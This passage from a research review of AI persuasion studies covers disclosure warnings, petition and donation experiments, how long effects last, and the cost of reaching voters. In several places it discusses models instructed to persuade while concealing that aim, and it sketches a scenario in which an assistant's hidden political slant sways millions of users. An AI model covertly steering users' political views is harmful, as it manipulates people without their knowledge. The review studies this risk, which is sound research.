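The brief version made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, yet it persuaded people at least as well. This is consistent with the link between claims and persuasion in the British trials. The contests with human persuaders suggest that halving the number of claims reduces persuasion by about 2.6 points. At that rate, a drop from 26 claims to 18 would reduce it by only about 1.5 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

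The announcement reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but only 132 people received it, so the true change could be anywhere from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase.

### Why the warnings differ in effect

The table below compares the effects of the warnings as percentages. Where the researchers reported a difference only in points, the percentage is that difference divided by the shift in the group without a warning.

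| Experiment | What people learned | Subject | Change in persuasion (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The model's aim and instructions | Policies | −54% (−73% to −35%) |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Political questions | −46% (−58% to −33%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model leans towards the other party | Economic misconceptions | −28% (−40% to −16%) |
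| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model may be biased in some way | Economic misconceptions | −2% (−17% to +12%) |
| Costello and colleagues | The model will try to change their mind | Conspiracy theories | −16% (−56% to +23%) |

The result for conspiracy theories is much less precise than the others. Its range includes no effect, a reduction of 28%, and even a reduction of 50%. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Costello and colleagues would have needed four to five times as many people to detect a 28% reduction equally reliably.

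But chance may not be the whole explanation. People who expect a debate also know that the AI will argue against them, and belief fell slightly further in that version than in the standard one. If we count the debate version as another announcement of intent and average the two, the loss in persuasive effect is about half a point, with a margin of error of roughly three and a half. That would rule out a 50% reduction, but not one of 28%.

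The effect of knowing that a model is trying to persuade could plausibly depend on the subject. A contested policy has reasonable arguments on both sides, so people who learn that the model must defend one side can infer that it is leaving out arguments for the other. It makes sense for them to give its argument less weight. Knowing the model's aim matters less when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer, because a fair adviser would present much the same evidence. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

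But the economic misconceptions DiGiuseppe and Robison studied were also partly factual, and the partisan warnings still reduced persuasion by about a quarter. The wording of a warning probably matters too. Theirs gave people a reason to doubt the model's evidence, while simply announcing that the model will try to change someone's mind is compatible with an honest argument.

More detail does not seem to make a warning more effective. Orchinik and Rand's few sentences worked about as well as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, which quoted the model's instructions. The sentences suggested manipulation and the card revealed concealment, and these signs of underhandedness may have mattered more than simply learning that the model was trying to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't show whether they did, because the card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together.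 Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the same set of warnings to people discussing policies and people discussing conspiracy theories.

### How people judge AI outreach

Disclosure may also affect whether people agree to talk. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to evaluate a description of campaign outreach on an issue that mattered to them. The description varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation.

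In both countries, people found persuasive outreach less acceptable and less beneficial than informational outreach, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. They judged AI outreach more harshly than human outreach in the same ways. But an intention to persuade clearly reduced willingness to take part only in Britain, and the use of AI did not clearly reduce it in either country.

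Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later found that an AI label alone did not harm the campaign's reputation. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because their trial did not compare an AI with a human campaigner. Nearly everyone in it knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label.

These judgments concern an imagined encounter, so they are weak evidence of what people would do if a campaign's chatbot contacted them. In the later trial, only five of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card left while it was on the screen. This is also weak evidence, because they were in a paid study and had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue. Someone contacted at home could delete the message after reading the first line of the card.

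### Matching a study to a real situation

People who use a labelled assistant know that it is an AI but usually have no reason to expect it to take sides. A trial that hides the model's instructions is therefore a good way to measure what a company could achieve by secretly giving its assistant a political aim. An AI label hardly matters in such a trial. Participants' trust in the assistant matters more, and an anonymous chat window may not reproduce it. Costello and colleagues pooled data from three experiments on conspiracy theories and found that the effect was about two points larger for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. If regular users of an assistant trust it more than the average panel member does, a panel trial will underestimate its effect on them, so researchers should use a product that participants recognize and ask them afterwards what they thought it was trying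 to do.

To measure how persuasive an unlabelled account that passes as human is, researchers have to make participants believe that a person is writing and check that they do. The model would also have to write as briefly and slowly as a person, which lowered its result by 4.2 points in the contest with elite debaters. An estimate from an unrestricted chatbot is therefore probably too high for such an account, apart from any effect of believing that the partner is human. Participants should also meet the account somewhere they don't expect an experiment, as in a covert study on Reddit.

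A study of a declared campaign bot needs to show participants the disclosure voters would see, word for word, and let them refuse the conversation. Otherwise its estimate could be far too high. In the British trials, where the models hid their aim, opinions moved by 9.4 points on average. Disclosure would leave 4.3 of those points if it removes 54% of any effect, but only 2.6 if it removes a fixed 6.8 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data don't clearly favour either assumption, since disclosure removed 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of their issues and 7.6 on the other half. Their data also come from people seeing the disclosure for the first time. Voters who had seen the same notice on every campaign message for a month might pay it less attention.

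## Attitudes, actions and lasting change

The experiments on disclosure measured how much a warning reduced the shift in people's ratings just after the chat. Almost all the results so far rest on ratings of this kind, which researchers use as a proxy for what people believe, what they will do and what they will still think next month. Whether ratings are a good proxy is a question of construct validity, and the answer may differ for each of the three. A driver whose support for road charges rises by nine points might forget the argument within days, or might agree for years without ever writing to a politician.

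Psychologists have long doubted that attitudes are a good guide to action. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, reviewed meta-analyses of the link. One found a correlation of only 0.14 between general attitudes and behaviour, and another found 0.39. Giving people knowledge had negligible effects on their behaviour. For example, vaccination campaigns that supplied information or corrected misinformation did not increase vaccination rates. This is a reason for caution in assuming that chatbots change behaviour, because their effect on attitudes seems to depend heavily on how many factual claims they make.

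### Asking for a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a chat changes what people do. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults who gave 17,950 responses. Software assigned each person one of eight real petitions, such as one from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament on the risk of nuclear war and one from Compassion in World Farming on the treatment of pigs. People in the treatment group then chatted for an average of seven minutes with a model instructed to win their signature without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

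Both groups then had the chance to sign the petition with their names and email addresses, so the results measure the effect of the conversation rather than the effect of being asked to sign. The researchers also gave people ways to raise money for the organization behind it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | +12.8 points |
| Signed the petition | Second | +19.7 points |
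| Kept a donation with the organization instead of switching charity | First | +11.3 points |
| Gave 25p to the organization instead of elsewhere | Second | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | First | +4.9 points |
| Clicks in an effort task | First | +2.3 clicks |

In the effort task, people could click up to 100 times, and each click earned the organization three pence. The extra clicks raised about seven pence per person, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The results for signatures are much stronger. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found them comparable to, and often larger than, the effects in other petition experiments, including some on face-to-face canvassing, although those experiments differ widely.

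Attitudes moved much less, so measuring attitudes alone would have made these conversations look fairly weak. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be 4.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. That is about half the average shift in the British attitude trials.

The ten petitions used across the two experiments were for causes such as fairer voting rules, less economic inequality and the right to work for asylum seekers. None were for lower taxes or less immigration, so the experiments provide little evidence about causes on the political right. Signing takes only a minute or two, and the researchers caution that the effects may not extend to more demanding behaviour such as getting vaccinated.

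### Different conversations for different goals

The researchers also checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, with five models each given three types of instructions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

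Giving facts about the issue shows the difference between changing attitudes and changing actions most clearly. In the first experiment, this strategy raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but it won no more signatures (12 points compared with 13). In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, leading them through increasingly firm commitments added 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

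Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Attitudes moved further in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

However, a correlation across 15 or eight conditions is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Even when the two experiments are combined, the interval reaches 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is quite possible.

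Random variation also pulls such correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance could shift its signing rate by nearly five points either way. In the second experiment, the signing rates for the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points, and chance probably accounts for about a third of the variation among the eight strategies. The finding about facts is better supported than the overall correlations, because it appeared in both experiments and comes from comparing much larger groups.

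By contrast, O'Keefe's earlier *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. This is far more evidence than 23 conditions in two experiments, so it would be premature to conclude that attitude trials generally provide no information about which messages lead to action.

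The two findings may be compatible. Every model in the petition experiments had instructions to win a signature, and some of the strategies were designed to turn existing agreement into action. These could easily change behaviour without changing attitudes. When two messages differ only in how well they argue for a policy, the one that changes more minds may well produce more action too.

### What a correlation between conditions leaves out

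The missing correlation is between the averages of whole groups, which can show a different pattern from the people in them, so a person's attitudes and actions may still be related. Suppose one model gives 100 people facts about road charges, while another helps 100 people plan when to sign a petition for the charges.

| Invented numbers | Model that gives facts | Model that helps people plan |
|---|---|---|
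| People who support the charges after the chat | 60 | 50 |
| Supporters who sign | 18 (30%) | 18 (36%) |
| Other people who sign | 2 (5%) | 2 (4%) |
| Total signatures | 20 | 20 |

In both groups, supporters of road charges are at least six times as likely to sign as everyone else, so people's opinions of the charges clearly help predict who will sign. Comparing the two models suggests instead that attitudes make no difference to signing, because the first model wins more support but both collect 20 signatures.

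*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar split in an experiment on charity chatbots. The eight chatbot versions, which differed in features such as how optimistic they sounded, did not significantly change people's decisions to donate. But people who felt more empathy, or trusted the chatbot more, tended to give more. A charity could use that result to predict who will donate, but not to choose among the eight versions.

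A chatbot that changes more minds will not necessarily collect more signatures, even if people who change their minds are more likely to sign. People who were already close to signing may have been more receptive to the argument. Finding out which chatbot gets more people to act requires randomly assigning people to chatbots and comparing how many in each group act.

### People who already agree

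Trials that measure attitudes can underestimate a chatbot's influence because they detect it mainly among people who disagree. Someone who already gives a policy the highest rating cannot move up the scale, but a chatbot could still prompt them to sign a petition, donate or vote for the first time. Political scientists call this mobilization, as distinct from persuasion.

In the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes occurred mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on behaviour mainly among those who did. The researchers concluded that a ceiling effect in supporters' ratings did not explain this pattern. But the analysis was exploratory, so the exact split is less certain than the overall effect on signing.

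Most of a chatbot's effect on what people do can come from mobilizing those who already agree. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people already support a petition. Chatting with the bot leaves their attitudes unchanged but raises the share who sign by 25 percentage points, which adds 150 signatures. Among the other 400, it shifts attitudes by ten points and raises the share who sign by five percentage points, which adds 20. In a trial that measured only attitudes, the average shift would be four points, and all of it would come from the group that added only 20 of the 170 extra signatures.

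Lin and colleagues found something similar in the American presidential trial. The models changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, but raised the stated likelihood of voting only among their own candidate's supporters. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris model than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump supporters was 2.2 points. In both groups, at least half had already put their likelihood at 100% and could not raise it. Among the rest, the differences were 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 points for Trump supporters.

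The effect did not appear consistently in other countries. With the standard instructions, the models had no clear overall effect on either side's supporters in Canada, and in Poland they raised stated likelihood only among Trzaskowski's supporters. The experiments also measured intentions, not votes. O'Keefe's review supports using intentions to compare messages, but a two-point rise in stated likelihood does not necessarily bring two more people in every hundred to the polls.

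### Donations of up to a pound

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but in the last of their four studies, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers. After the chat, each of 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well because their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

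Compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's advantage was therefore 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (95% range 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, by six percentage points, and donors who had talked to Claude gave about 13 pence more than donors who had talked to a canvasser.

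The difference of 14.7 pence is a better summary than the claim that the model was three times as effective. That ratio is very uncertain because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, which probably held them back as it did in the contests over attitudes.

This experiment shows that a model can influence a choice that costs people money. Every penny donated came out of the participant's own bonus, whereas moving a slider costs nothing. A participant might give 20 pence to be polite, but politeness cannot easily explain why Claude raised more, because people did not know whether their partner was human and had at least as much reason to be polite to a canvasser as to a machine.

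However, participants could give away at most £1, which the researchers had just given them and which they could earn in five minutes at the study's rate of pay. Between 2016 and 2023, the canvassing firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Someone deciding whether to give £36 of their own money may think about rent or other charities, which hardly matter when the most they can lose is £1.

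The first petition experiment provides some evidence on whether the effect shrinks as the stakes rise, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus between 50 pence and £4. The chat raised donations by eight pence on average and by 12 pence when the bonus was £2 or £4, which implies about four pence for the two smaller bonuses. As a share of the money available, the effect was roughly 5% for the smaller bonuses and 4% for the larger ones. The share did not fall sharply as the stakes rose, but even a £4 bonus is a much smaller stake than a monthly donation.

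### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited back everyone from their four studies. 2,782 people from the three studies on policy attitudes rated the same statements again, a median of ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect just after the chat | Effect at the follow-up (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
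| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About 14% of the models' effect remained at the follow-up, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, though the figures are too imprecise to show that the effect of talking to a person fades faster. The models were still more persuasive than the human persuaders, but their lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

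Participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months after their chat. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. Claude's estimated advantage was 1.4 pence (range −2.2 to 5.0), down from the original 14.7 pence.

In earlier work, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect persisted in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If an effect lost about 60% of its size every month, 12.9 points would shrink to almost nothing within ten months. The remaining 1.9 points therefore suggest that effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two projects used different models and issues.

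*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was at least as large two weeks after the interaction as it was immediately afterward. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant.

### A misleading measure of persistence

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the chat. They checked how well each person's immediate change in candidate preference predicted the change that remained at that point, and concluded that slightly more than a third of the effect had persisted. This method makes good use of limited data, but its estimate can include changes the chatbot did not cause.

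A woman whose settled opinion is 60 on the scale might carelessly answer 50 the first time, then 60 a few minutes later and 60 again after a month. Her ten-point change would seem to have lasted completely, even though nobody persuaded her. Errors like this could produce a high persistence figure even in a population that no one had tried to persuade. If any two of a person's ratings correlated at 0.9, the method would give about 0.47, higher than the 0.34 that Lin and colleagues found.

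Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and acknowledge that it does not measure a causal effect. They consider serious distortion unlikely because only a few minutes separated the first two ratings. But a careless first answer can distort the result no matter how soon the second one follows.

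Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. When Lin and colleagues did this, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Their debriefing may also have weakened the effect by telling participants that the models had instructions to persuade them, a warning that a campaign would not normally give.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues used follow-ups to test whether the effect of a conversation spreads to new beliefs. In 2024, they had a model discuss conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with people who found them plausible. Two months later, after a second attempt, these people's odds of believing that the truth about it would be hidden from most people were about half those of the control groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment after the killing of the activist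 Charlie Kirk in 2025, the conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later, although people's general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. Earlier conversations about well-known conspiracy theories had reduced belief in them, and the reduction lasted for the two months that researchers tracked it. Changes in beliefs about well-documented events may last longer than changes in opinions on policy, where people keep hearing arguments from the other side.

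### Who comes back

Selective dropout can distort a follow-up even if nobody left the original trial, because people decide whether to return. If participants whom the model irritated ignore the invitation to the follow-up, the treatment group will look more persuaded than it was.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues found signs of this after the Kirk experiment, where whether people returned was related to their group and their belief after the chat. One remedy is to estimate each person's chance of returning and give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones. If people of a certain kind had a 50% chance of coming back, each one who did would count twice. The result from the Trump experiment held after this correction. However, weighting can account only for differences that the researchers measured.

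About 69% of participants returned for the attitude follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. People who had talked to models and people who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, and the models' lead remained after reweighting and in a calculation of how much selective return could have changed it. By a further rough calculation, if the models' effect had vanished completely among the 31% who did not return, the average effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

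### Politeness and real change

Effects that last for months are evidence against the idea that participants just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. At the follow-up, people rated a statement without having just discussed it. To please the researchers, they would have had to remember which side their partner had taken ten months earlier, and many had discussed several issues. Some might have remembered their own last answer and repeated it to seem consistent, but that is much more plausible after one month than after ten.

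This argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real changes of mind that faded, polite answers that never reflected a change, or both. If five of the 12.9 points had been politeness, the real effect would have started at 7.9 points, and about 24% of it would have survived instead of 14%. Demand effects in the first measurement therefore make real persuasion look less durable than it is.

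How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to voters in January needs the effect to last until an autumn election, and at the rate measured here most of it would be gone by then. If the conversation took place on the eve of the vote, the effect would need to last only a day. A petition signature counts as soon as the person signs, and it also adds the signer to the organization's mailing list, so the organization can ask again. Save the Children keeps the money from the first donation even if the donor gives no more than anyone else the next time.

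## Paid attention and the difficulty of reaching people

A campaign that wants to talk to voters just before an election has to find people who are willing to talk, whereas researchers can pay them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost £2.80, and the participants had already joined a panel to answer questions for a fee. People in this kind of forced exposure agree to take part and can leave early, but they did not go looking for an argument about road charges, and most of them would probably never have had one otherwise.

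Critics of these trials and the researchers who run them most often cite forced exposure as the reason to expect smaller effects in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. According to LSE's announcement of the large British trials, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the researchers think that long, information-dense conversations may be both the most persuasive and the hardest to bring about.

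Forced exposure could matter far more than the other artificial features of these experiments. Telling people about the model's aim roughly halved its effect, and making the model write as briefly and slowly as a debater reduced the effect by about a third. But the model has no effect on people who never open the chat, and they may be nearly everyone a campaign approaches.

### Receiving and accepting a message

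The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person has to receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and then has to accept it:

chance of persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received.

In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to resist them. People who ignore politics are less able to resist messages but receive few of them. As an invented example, suppose a close follower has an 80% chance of receiving a message and a 5% chance of then accepting it, while someone who ignores politics has chances of 5% and 40%. In a trial where both receive the argument, the person who ignores politics is eight times as likely to be persuaded. In ordinary life, that person is half as likely as the close follower to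 change their mind (2% versus 4%).

Most chatbot trials ensure that nearly all participants receive the message, and measure only whether they accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) object in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that campaigns spend heavily on advertising, phone calls and home visits just to get voters to pay attention. A comparison that leaves out this cost could make chatbots look more threatening than they are.

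### From conversations to supporters

A simple model adds the missing steps:

influence = people approached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that persists − what other messages would have done anyway.

Suppose a campaign for road charges advertises a chatbot to ten million adults, and in a trial the chatbot added nine supporters for every hundred people who chatted with it.

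| Step (invented numbers) | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who see the invitation | 10 million | 10 million people |
| Share who chat | 1% | 100,000 conversations |
| Effect on those who chat | 9 percentage points | 9,000 extra supporters |
| Share of the effect left on polling day | 30% | 2,700 extra supporters |
| Supporters whom other messages would have won anyway | 1,500 | 1,200 extra supporters |

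The chatbot has changed the outcome by about one person in 8,300, even though the trial's nine-point estimate was accurate. The trial measures only the third row. Follow-up surveys give a rough idea of the fourth. In the British follow-ups, between 14% and 42% of the effect remained, depending on the delay and the project. Ordinary persuasion trials do not measure the other rows.

The last row is the easiest to forget. In this example, it is a video that the campaign would have shown the same people if it had not built the chatbot. If the video would have won 3,000 lasting supporters, then switching to the chatbot has left the campaign with 300 fewer. The correction can also favor the chatbot. People who use it for ten minutes may see ten fewer minutes of a rival's advertising, in which case it also keeps the campaign from losing some supporters to the rival.

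Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing. They add that because much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, a chatbot that gets some facts wrong could leave people better or worse informed, depending on what it replaces.

### Who agrees to talk

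Multiplying the share of people who engage by the trial's effect gives the wrong answer if those who accept the invitation are more or less persuadable than the trial's participants. Suppose that a fifth of adults follow politics closely and would move by five points if they chatted with the model, while everyone else would move by ten. A trial that recruits a representative sample would find an average effect of nine points. But if 4% of the close followers accept the campaign's invitation, compared with 0.25% of everyone else, four in five conversations are with close followers and the average effect is only six points.

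The error could just as easily be in the other direction. Suppose the same fifth of adults trust chatbots and would move by 13 points, while everyone else would move by eight. The trial average would again be nine points, but with the same response rates, the average among those who chat would be 12.

Both patterns are consistent with Lin and colleagues' election trials, where effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people who were more involved in politics. Either group might be keener than average to discuss politics with a machine. A paid trial can't show which group would be more common among people who do so unpaid, because it gives everyone the same reason to take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the models' lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but everyone in those subgroups had joined a panel and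 opted into the study.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to quantify the step that trials leave out, which is reaching people. They first ran two survey experiments to measure how much a message persuades people once it reaches them. In one, 5,150 people each watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition charged to state residents, or discussed the same policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chat and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points after five weeks. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

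The other experiment had 5,267 participants and compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements persuaded almost the same share of people, averaged over the three issues. The advertisements did slightly better on a finer five-point scale.

Neither method was clearly better once people had received the message, so the comparison depended on what it cost to reach them. To estimate the cost of recruiting people for conversations, the researchers placed one advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat and another offering them $1 to chat, and calculated what the same conversation would cost on Prolific. For conventional campaigning, they used unskippable YouTube advertisements.

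| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat for $1, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For example, $2.39 ÷ 0.05 is about $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in 2026 gives a range of $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of a policy about a month later, which is very different from a changed vote.

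The result depends on how much of each survey effect is assumed to survive in real use. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect in their survey would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, arguing that campaign contact often has minimal effects in practice and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its survey effect, which they list as a limitation.

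If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the median answer, its lasting effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7. The chatbot would then be at least six times as expensive, even if its own effect were not discounted. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. The researchers assumed $50 per thousand views, as practitioners had paid around the 2024 election, whereas Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, an advertisement that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

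Survey effects should be discounted less for a chat than for an advertisement, because someone who types replies has received at least part of the message, while someone shown a video can look away. However, of the 102 people who wrote to the chatbot after seeing the $1 offer, 29 sent only one message, while the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that their Prolific participants seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who came through Meta. If the effect on the unpaid recruits from Meta were less than about three-quarters of the survey effect, they would cost more than the $100 estimated for advertising. The study is therefore much better evidence of what it costs to start a conversation than of whether chatbots persuade people more cheaply than advertising does.

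### Why conventional campaigning scaled better

Prolific is the cheapest method in the table, but it would run out of people first. It had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. The survey results also apply most directly to these users. Meta has a far larger audience, but most users ignored the invitation. The $1 offer appeared to 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person made at least two statements, a response rate of 0.9%.

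YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, which would win 21,000 supporters at the assumed effect of 0.05 points. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta would win 57,000, if the response rate held and the chats kept their full effect. The chatbot's higher total requires an audience three times as large. Chen and colleagues add that people respond more readily to a university, which ran these advertisements, than to other sponsors. If YouTube advertisements kept the median 14% of their survey effect, the same month would win 294,000 supporters.

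Models have become more persuasive since then. The chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 13 in the cost study. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, which nobody has measured, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47. More persuasive models would still have no effect on the 99% of people who scroll past the invitation.

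### Exposure and persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who co-led the large British trials, thinks that the effect of digital messages in general usually depends more on how many people see them than on how persuasive they are. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

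The trial results fit this argument. In Britain, the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 percentage points, only 1.7 times the average of 9.4. An audience of a thousand can grow twelvefold, but an effect of nine points cannot, because it would exceed 100 points. In a note on research about attention, the political scientist Alexander Coppock says studies consistently find that people who receive a message move towards it by small and fairly similar amounts. He thinks much less is known about what gets their attention.

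Hornik (2002) reached a similar conclusion about public health campaigns, arguing that differences in exposure predict their success better than differences in message quality. Several well-known American programmes to prevent heart disease had inconsistent results, perhaps because they never achieved heavy exposure. Programmes that used every available channel at once reached more people, and some appear to have had important effects. The two groups of programmes also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

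Tappin's argument also helps explain why a plain message can be a better choice than a conversation. In Britain, a short text by GPT-4o had about two-thirds the effect of a conversation with the model. If ten people will read the text for every one who will chat, the text has nearly seven times the total effect.

However, a persuader can't necessarily control a factor that varies widely. Audience size varies so much partly because of fame, luck and money. A campaign may find it easier to gain three points by rewriting a model's instructions than to double its audience, even though audience size matters more overall.

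Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, apply similar reasoning to AI and politics as a whole. AI makes political content easy to produce, but they expect most people to go on consuming little political news and lasting change in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. More content does not create more attention. Someone who reads five political posts a day will probably still read about five when ten times as many are available, so the new posts mostly compete with the old ones. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that political content has to compete with entertainment.

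Nyhan and colleagues make two exceptions to this forecast. They expect AI to matter most where it lets groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and where governments that control AI development can build their preferred narratives into the models. The second exception is important because people come to those models on their own.

### The audience that chatbots already have

The strongest reply to the argument from exposure is that a popular assistant doesn't need to advertise to get people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, gives an early version of this reply, arguing that persuaders have always lacked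 time for personal interaction, which is probably why friends and partners influence people more than campaigns do. A model that talks with someone for hours could therefore have a large effect without superhuman skill.

Suppose that 20 million people ask an assistant about road charges during a year, and that a hidden slant in its answers persuades one person in 200. That adds 100,000 supporters, compared with 9,000 for the invented campaign before any fading. The assistant is one-eighteenth as persuasive per person but has about 11 times the total effect. Tappin's reasoning supports this reply as much as it supports the scepticism, because the assistant's larger effect comes from reaching more people.

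But the reply does not help an ordinary campaign, which can't instruct someone else's assistant to argue for its side. It applies to the companies that run the models, to governments with power over those companies, and to anyone who secretly gains control of a model, a danger that *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* describes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

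The size of the slant's effect is also a guess. The trials measured nine-minute arguments, whereas a user might ask one question about road charges and read three sentences, and many users never ask about politics. Frequent use could make up for some of this if small effects add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media add up and that the effect of a single exposure fades quickly. We don't know whether the effects of chatbots add up too, and a single conversation in a survey can't test this.

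### Falling costs and small targets

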